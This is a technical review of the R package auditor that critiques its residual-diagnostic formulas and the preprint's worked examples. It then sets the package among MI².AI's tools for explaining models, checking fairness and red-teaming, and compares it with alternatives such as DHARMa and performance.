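The preprint's formula for the standardised residual lacks a square root, so it divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 100, a residual of 200 would become 0.02 instead of 2. The code in *Create Model Residuals Explanation* divides by the standard deviation.

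This plot also puts observed values on its horizontal axis by default, which can make constant variance look like changing variance. With R² = 0.8, the expected residual is about 0.9 residual standard deviations for an observation two standard deviations above the mean, and about −0.9 for an observation equally far below it. Absolute residuals therefore tend to be larger at both ends of the plot. Setting `variable = "_y_hat_"` again avoids the problem.

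The peak score is a numerical check for the same fault. A peak is a residual whose absolute value is at least as large as every earlier one, and the score is the share of residuals that are peaks. If the absolute residuals are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the peaks are 1, 3 and 5 and the score is 0.75.

Gosiewska and Biecek write that the score is close to 1 when the variance changes. This is a poor guide. If the residuals are in random order, the i-th is the largest so far with probability 1/i, so 1,000 residuals have about

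1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

peaks, and a score of about 0.0075. Even if their standard deviation grew steadily from 1 to 1,000, the score would stay well below 0.1, because one large residual prevents many later ones from being peaks. A score close to 1 requires the absolute residuals to grow at almost every step. If the variance falls along the order, the score also tends to fall, so a low score doesn't show that the variance is constant.

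The order of the data matters a great deal, but the code in *Peak Score* never uses the function's `variable` argument. To check whether the errors grow with the predictions, a user has to sort the data by prediction before calling `explain()`.

The peak, runs and Durbin-Watson functions also mishandle new data. They compute new predictions but then use the residuals already stored in the explainer. For the peak score, the new data change only the divisor. The runs code and the code in *Durbin-Watson Score* return a result based on the old residuals if the new data have the same number of rows, and usually stop with an error if they don't. Creating a new explainer for the new data solves the problem.

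### Half-normal plots

A half-normal plot compares a model's residuals with those expected if the model were correct. It plots the sorted absolute residuals against the values expected from a half-normal distribution, which is the distribution of a normal variable's absolute value. The software then simulates new responses from the fitted model, refits the model to them and collects the new residuals. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the simulated values at each position form an envelope. If many of the real points fall outside it, the model fits poorly.

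The residuals don't have to be normally distributed, because the envelope comes from the model. *Model fit audit*, another tutorial for the package, applies the plot to a binomial model, which describes counts of successes in a fixed number of trials. The model fails the check because the data are overdispersed, meaning the counts vary more than a binomial distribution allows. A plot of average predictions could easily fail to show this.

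The method needs a model that can generate new responses, so it isn't fully model-agnostic. A model that returns only a predicted price doesn't specify how actual prices scatter around that prediction. auditor runs the simulations with the hnp package, and *Create Halfnormal Explanation* adds code for random forests. That code draws simulated classes from the forest's predicted class probabilities, so it works for classification but not for a forest that predicts prices. For all other models, the function passes `halfnormal = FALSE` to hnp, which produces an ordinary normal plot of signed residuals, despite the function's name.

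The half-normal score is based on how many of the m simulated residuals for each observation are at least as large as the real one. It is the sum of these counts' distances from m/2, so a lower score means a better fit. For n observations, the preprint's version ranges from 0 to nm/2, while the code in *Half-Normal Score* scales each distance to between 0 and 1, giving a range from 0 to n. More seriously, the code treats the model's text label as another simulated residual. In R 4.0 and later, converting that text to a number gives a missing value, which should make the whole score missing. The plot doesn't depend on this calculation.

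### Influential observations

Cook's distance measures how much all the predictions change when one observation is left out of the training data:

Dᵢ = Σⱼ(ŷⱼ − ŷⱼ₍ᵢ₎)² / (p × s²)

Here ŷⱼ₍ᵢ₎ is the prediction for observation j after refitting without observation i, p is the number of coefficients and s² is the mean squared error. The preprint's definition has n in place of p, although its shortcut formula for linear models correctly uses p:

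Dᵢ = (rᵢ² / (p × s²)) × hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)²

The leverage hᵢ measures how unusual the observation's inputs are. Suppose a model has two coefficients and two observations each have a residual of 2s. If their leverages are 0.01 and 0.2, their Cook's distances are about 0.02 and 0.63, so the second observation has about 30 times the influence of the first by this measure.

The shortcut formula fails on Anscombe's fourth data set, where the point that determines the slope has a residual of 0 and a leverage of 1, the maximum, so the formula divides zero by zero. A plot of the data immediately shows that this one point determines the slope.

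For models other than linear and generalized linear models, the code in *Score based on Cooks Distance* refits the model once for each observation. It uses the model's `update` method, which refits a model with changed settings in R and which *Cook's distances* lists as a requirement. Refitting can be slow. The tutorial *Observation influence audit* computes the distances only for its linear model.

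The explainer must contain the training data, including the target column that users otherwise leave out, because refitting uses the model's formula. For a random forest, the distances also include noise, since two forests fitted to the same data give slightly different predictions. A small distance may therefore reflect only this randomness.

`plot_cooksdistance()` labels the three largest Cook's distances by default, whether or not they are unusual. In the preprint's apartment example, the three labelled flats don't differ much from the others.

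### The auditorData audit

The preprint's longest example combines several of these checks on `auditorData`, an artificial data set of 2,000 observations. Gosiewska and Biecek generated 1,998 of them from the formula

y = 20(X1 − 1)² + 2(X2 − 0.25)(X2 − 0.5)(X2 − 1) + 22·X3 − 1 + 5·X4·X1 + noise

X1, X2 and X3 are uniform between 0 and 1, and X4 is 0, 1 or 4. The six rows printed in the preprint match the formula to within about 0.1, much more closely than expected from the stated noise parameter of 0.5. A good model should therefore leave very small residuals. The other two observations are planted outliers with y values of 92 and 98, each about 80 above the formula's value.

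The example compares a linear regression, a random forest and a support vector regression, all with default settings. On the ranking plot, the forest has the best MSE and RROC scores, support vector regression has the best MAE and REC scores, and the linear model is worst on all four. The outliers can explain why the scores favor different models. Two residuals of 80 among 2,000 observations add only 0.08 to the MAE but 6.4 to the MSE. The linear model's MSE would be about 6 without them, so they roughly double it.

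Auditing on the training data gives the forest an advantage here. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the data, and about 63% of these resamples include any given outlier. If this moves the forest's predictions for the outliers halfway towards the observed values, the outliers' contribution to the MSE falls from 6.4 to 1.6. Support vector regression limits the influence of any single point, so it leaves the outliers with large residuals. The forest may therefore do better on MSE and RROC almost entirely because it has partly memorised two false values, which wouldn't help it predict new data.

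The largest residuals, labelled in the residual plot, belong to observations 1999 and 2000. Gosiewska and Biecek say the plot confirms that these outliers strongly influence all three models, but a residual plot shows only the size of the errors. Cook's distance, or a comparison of predictions before and after refitting without them, would test their influence. The outlier check in `check_residuals()` would also find them easily. Their residuals in the linear model are roughly 23 standard deviations from zero, while the check's expected value for the largest of 2,000 normal residuals is about 3.5. However, the check always lists the five lowest and five highest residuals, so being listed is not itself evidence of a problem.

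After removing the outliers and refitting the models, Gosiewska and Biecek find that support vector regression leads on all four scores. This result is more believable than the forest's earlier lead, because scores on training data usually overstate a forest's performance more than that of a support vector regression with default settings. The formula behind the data is known, so they could easily have generated another 2,000 observations to test this result on new data. The printed code gives the new explainers their old names but then calls `au_lm_new`, `au_svm_new` and `au_rf_new`, so it won't run until the names are corrected.

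The audit is most useful for diagnosing the linear model. When Gosiewska and Biecek split the residual density by X4, its shape changes between levels for the linear model but not for the other two. The linear model's residuals also form three groups when plotted against X1, and Gosiewska and Biecek match these groups to the three levels of X4. These patterns appear because the formula includes the interaction 5·X4·X1, which makes the effect of X1 depend on X4, while the linear model gives X1 the same slope at every level of X4.

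| X4 | Share of observations | Slope from the interaction | Slope left in the residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −4.75 |
| 1 | 35% | 5 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 15% | 20 | +15.25 |

The linear model fits the average interaction slope of 4.75, so differences from that average remain in the residuals. It also cannot fit the squared term in X1, so the plot should show residuals about 3.3 too high at both ends of the X1 range and 1.7 too low in the middle. The preprint doesn't discuss this fault. Adding the interaction and the square of X1 to the regression would remove nearly all of its error, since the only other nonlinear term, in X2, is very small. Gosiewska and Biecek don't try this, although the expanded model would probably be as accurate as the support vector regression and much easier to interpret.

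## The package's place in MI².AI's work on auditing models

auditor belongs to DrWhy, MI².AI's collection of R packages for examining predictive models. Biecek formed the group in 2016, according to its membership page, *The Team*. Biecek writes that its members come mostly from the mathematics and computer science departments of the University of Warsaw and Warsaw University of Technology.

### auditor in the DrWhy collection

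The group sorts the DrWhy packages into four classes. Model adapters, such as DALEX, put models from different sources into a common format. Model-agnostic explainers work on any model in that format, and model-specific explainers work on one kind of model, such as random forests. Packages for automated exploration run several methods at once and produce a report. One of them, modelDown, generates a website that includes results from auditor.

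auditor is a model-agnostic explainer, and its task is to validate models and diagnose their residuals. Other packages in the same class deal with how a model reaches its predictions. For example, ingredients measures how much each variable matters, and iBreakDown divides a single prediction into contributions from each variable.

CRAN, the main public repository for R packages, lists two packages that use Gosiewska and Biecek's auditor. The first, arenar, generates data for Arena, a web application for comparing models interactively (Piątyszek and Biecek, 2020). It imports auditor, so installing arenar also installs auditor.

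The second is DALEXtra. CRAN's *Package {DALEXtra}* lists auditor among its optional packages. DALEXtra creates DALEX explainers for models built with the Python libraries scikit-learn and keras or the Java library h2o. Because auditor accepts DALEX explainers, a user can audit the residuals of a Python neural network in R. Cook's distances are an exception, because auditor would have to refit the network through R. The DrWhy collection's developers created both packages, so CRAN lists no outside package that builds on auditor.

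### Residuals in the group's book and Python package

*Explanatory Model Analysis*, a 2021 book by Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski, has a chapter on residual diagnostics. R4DS's *Residual-Diagnostics Plots*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, says that residuals can reveal individual problem cases as well as systematic errors from a missing variable or a wrongly specified relationship. R4DS's *Pros and cons* adds that the patterns can be hard to interpret and may not show which part of the model to change.

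In the apartment example, a partial-dependence profile of the random forest revealed that the linear model had missed the effect of construction year. The profile suggested a U-shaped relationship between construction year and price, as Biecek and Burzykowski recall in a later chapter, *Summary of Dataset-level Exploration*. The two clumps of residuals had not revealed the missed effect. To draw such a profile, the software sets the construction year of every apartment to the same value, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other years.

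The same chapter combines several methods to examine a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. A plot of residuals against age shows slightly larger residuals, on average, for passengers between 20 and 40. The model therefore slightly underestimates their chances of survival compared with other passengers', though Biecek and Burzykowski don't consider the bias excessive.

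Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues (2021) introduced dalex, a Python package for explaining models interactively and checking their fairness. Its `model_diagnostics()` method lets users plot residuals against the predictions or any variable. dalex has no RROC curves or Cook's distances, so Python users who want auditor's more specialised tools still need R.

### From residuals to red-teaming

Red-teaming means looking for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. The group's programme page, *MI²RedTeam*, lists auditor alongside work on several problems that residuals cannot reveal.

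This broader work had begun by 2019, the year of the R Journal article, when Gosiewska and Biecek also published a study of language models with Barbara Rychalska and Dominika Basaj. They added typing errors and misspellings to texts and measured the models' performance on the altered texts. High performance on the original texts did not guarantee robustness to the errors. An audit of residuals on clean text alone would miss this weakness.

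Jakub Wiśniewski and Biecek's fairmodels (2022) checks whether a classifier treats groups of people differently. Residuals may not be enough for this. For example, an imaginary bank uses a model to predict each applicant's chance of repaying a loan, and lends to anyone with a predicted chance above 0.5.

| Group | Predicted chance | Applicants | Would repay | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
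| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 0 |

The mean residual is zero at every predicted value in both groups. Yet the bank lends to 45 of the 50 people in group 1 who would repay, and to none of the 40 in group 2. A fairness check finds the problem by comparing these two shares.

survex (2023), by Mikołaj Spytek and colleagues, explains survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, the time of death is unknown and there is no ordinary residual. survex can still show which variables affect the model's predictions for such patients.

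The package still includes residuals, however. Its help page *model_diagnostics.surv_explainer* describes a function that calculates two kinds designed for survival data, martingale and deviance residuals. A martingale residual is the number of events observed for a patient (0 or 1) minus the number the model predicted over the same period. If a patient is alive after three years and the model predicted 0.7 deaths, the residual is −0.7. Deviance residuals rescale these values to make them more symmetric.

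Two studies from 2022 showed that people can manipulate explanations by altering the data. Hubert Baniecki and Biecek changed SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input variables, and with Wojciech Kretowicz they changed partial-dependence profiles. These profiles average predictions over a data set, so altered data can change the curve even if the model stays the same. Residuals on the original data would not reveal the manipulation. auditor has a similar weakness, because an analyst could improve every plot by leaving the worst-predicted flats out of the data.

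In 2024 the group tested the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in images. Krzysztof Jankowski and colleagues examined how changes in an image's style affect the outlines and whether an attacker can disrupt them. They also asked whether someone could use the model to recognise celebrities' faces. Measures of error cannot reveal this threat to privacy, because it arises when the model recognises a face correctly.

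Another 2024 study, by Vladimir Zaigrajew and colleagues, is closer to what auditor is usually used for, because its models estimate numerical soil properties from images that record many wavelengths of light. The researchers used SHAP to look for flaws in the best-performing model, then used their findings to improve it. Residuals could have shown where the estimates were wrong, but SHAP shows which inputs the model relied on.

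### Auditing at the Centre for Credible AI

Biecek now also directs the Centre for Credible AI, which Warsaw University of Technology opened on 1 June 2025. The Centre has almost 30 million złoty for 2025–2029 and plans to develop commercial tools for auditing AI, set standards for audits in business, and run an independent observatory that monitors widely used systems. According to its *our team* page, one of its teams tests foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) that combine text, images and structured data.

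In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek (2025) propose a discipline devoted to studying trained models, in which "auditing" has a different emphasis than in the auditor papers. They use "model auditing" and "red teaming" as names for the same activity, and they mention neither residuals nor auditor. Many of their examples involve systems that output text. They cite a study in which about 1% of the transcripts from OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper contained invented sentences. Auditor cannot analyse such errors directly, because a residual is the difference between an observed number and a predicted one.

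Residuals still fit into the paper's scheme for evaluating models. Biecek and Samek define level 0 for no evaluation and five more levels that depend on the data. The last column of the table shows how auditor could help at each.

| Level | Data used for evaluation | Possible use of auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training data | Checking fit and finding influential observations |
| 2 | Held-out data similar to the training data | Auditing ordinary predictive performance |
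| 3 | Data from another period, region or device | Repeating the audit under changed conditions |
| 4 | Cases chosen to make the model fail, with limited access to the model | Analysing the errors once another method has found the cases |
| 5 | Cases chosen to make the model fail, with full access to the model | Analysing the errors once another method has found the cases |

The preprint's `auditorData` example is at level 1 and the apartment audit is at level 2. A user can reach level 3 with the same code by giving `explain()` different data, such as flats sold in a later year or another city. Biecek and Samek write that audit teams in financial institutions test at this level, especially for influential models such as credit-scoring models.

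Changing the data can also reveal that a model makes correct predictions for the wrong reason. Biecek and Samek describe a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its residuals would be small on any test set where the wolves stand in snow and the huskies don't. Photographs of wolves on grass would produce large residuals, but someone would have to suspect the shortcut or happen to collect such photographs.

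In February 2026 the Centre for Credible AI announced S(H)NAP, a method for auditing models that predict lung cancer risk. It creates test cases using generative AI and interventions, changing part of an input to see how the prediction responds. A residual audit uses inputs as they are, so it can show that a risk estimate is wrong but not which feature of a scan caused the error.

### Maintenance and use

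auditor itself has changed little in recent years. R-universe, a service that builds and tests R packages, lists ten releases of the package by Gosiewska and colleagues. Eight date from 2018 to 2020, one from 2021, and the latest, version 1.3.5, from 30 October 2023. The code hasn't changed since then, so the faults in its scores remain.

Gosiewska maintains the package, although the group's membership page lists her among its alumni. She made 363 of the 495 contributions that R-universe counts. Biecek's biography for a 2026 event by ELLIIT, a Swedish research network, still lists auditor and DALEX among his main packages, but wrongly calls him auditor's maintainer.

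The package still runs on current software. CRAN (2026) checked it on 19 November with the development version of R on Debian Linux and found no problems. The check ran the package's examples and tests and rebuilt its tutorials. A wrong formula can still pass if no test covers it, as the faulty half-normal score did. According to CRAN (2026), Biecek packaged the current release of DALEX on 15 July, so auditor also works with a recent version of the package it depends on.

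R-universe's page of 12 November 2026 lists 2,131 downloads in the latest month. This figure can include repeated and automated installations, and it doesn't show how many people used the package for an audit or what they found.

### Other R packages for model diagnostics

DHARMa and performance are alternatives for people who work mainly with statistical regression models. DHARMa is especially useful when the variance should change with the prediction. In a Poisson model, a common model for counts, the variance equals the mean, so the standard deviation is 2 when the model predicts 4 events and 10 when it predicts 100. auditor's ordinary residual plot would therefore show a funnel even if the model were correct.

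DHARMa avoids this by simulating many new outcomes for each observation from the fitted model. If 200 of 250 simulated values are below the observed one, the scaled residual is 0.8. For a correct model, these residuals spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every predicted value. *DHARMA diagnostics*, a page of course notes, explains that DHARMa's main plot has two panels, one for the assumed noise distribution and one for the systematic part of the model.

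Like auditor's half-normal plot, this method needs a model that can generate new outcomes. DHARMa also accepts simulations from elsewhere, but users must then decide how outcomes scatter around the predictions.

The `check_model()` function in the performance package draws a set of diagnostic plots for a regression model in one step. One of its checks is for collinearity, which occurs when inputs are so strongly related that the model cannot separate their effects. Surface area and number of rooms may cause this problem in a model of flat prices. auditor has no check for collinearity, and the residuals can look normal even when the coefficients for both inputs are very uncertain. auditor is better for comparing a regression with a random forest or a support vector machine, because it can draw the same residual plots for all of them.

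A newer package, autovi, is designed to automate the reading of residual plots. *Automated Residual Plot Assessment With the R Package autovi* (2026) describes its computer vision model, which takes a residual plot and facts such as the number of observations, and estimates how far the residuals depart from those of a correctly specified model. This could help users who find the patterns hard to judge by eye. But like DHARMa, autovi requires the model being checked to specify how its residuals should be distributed.
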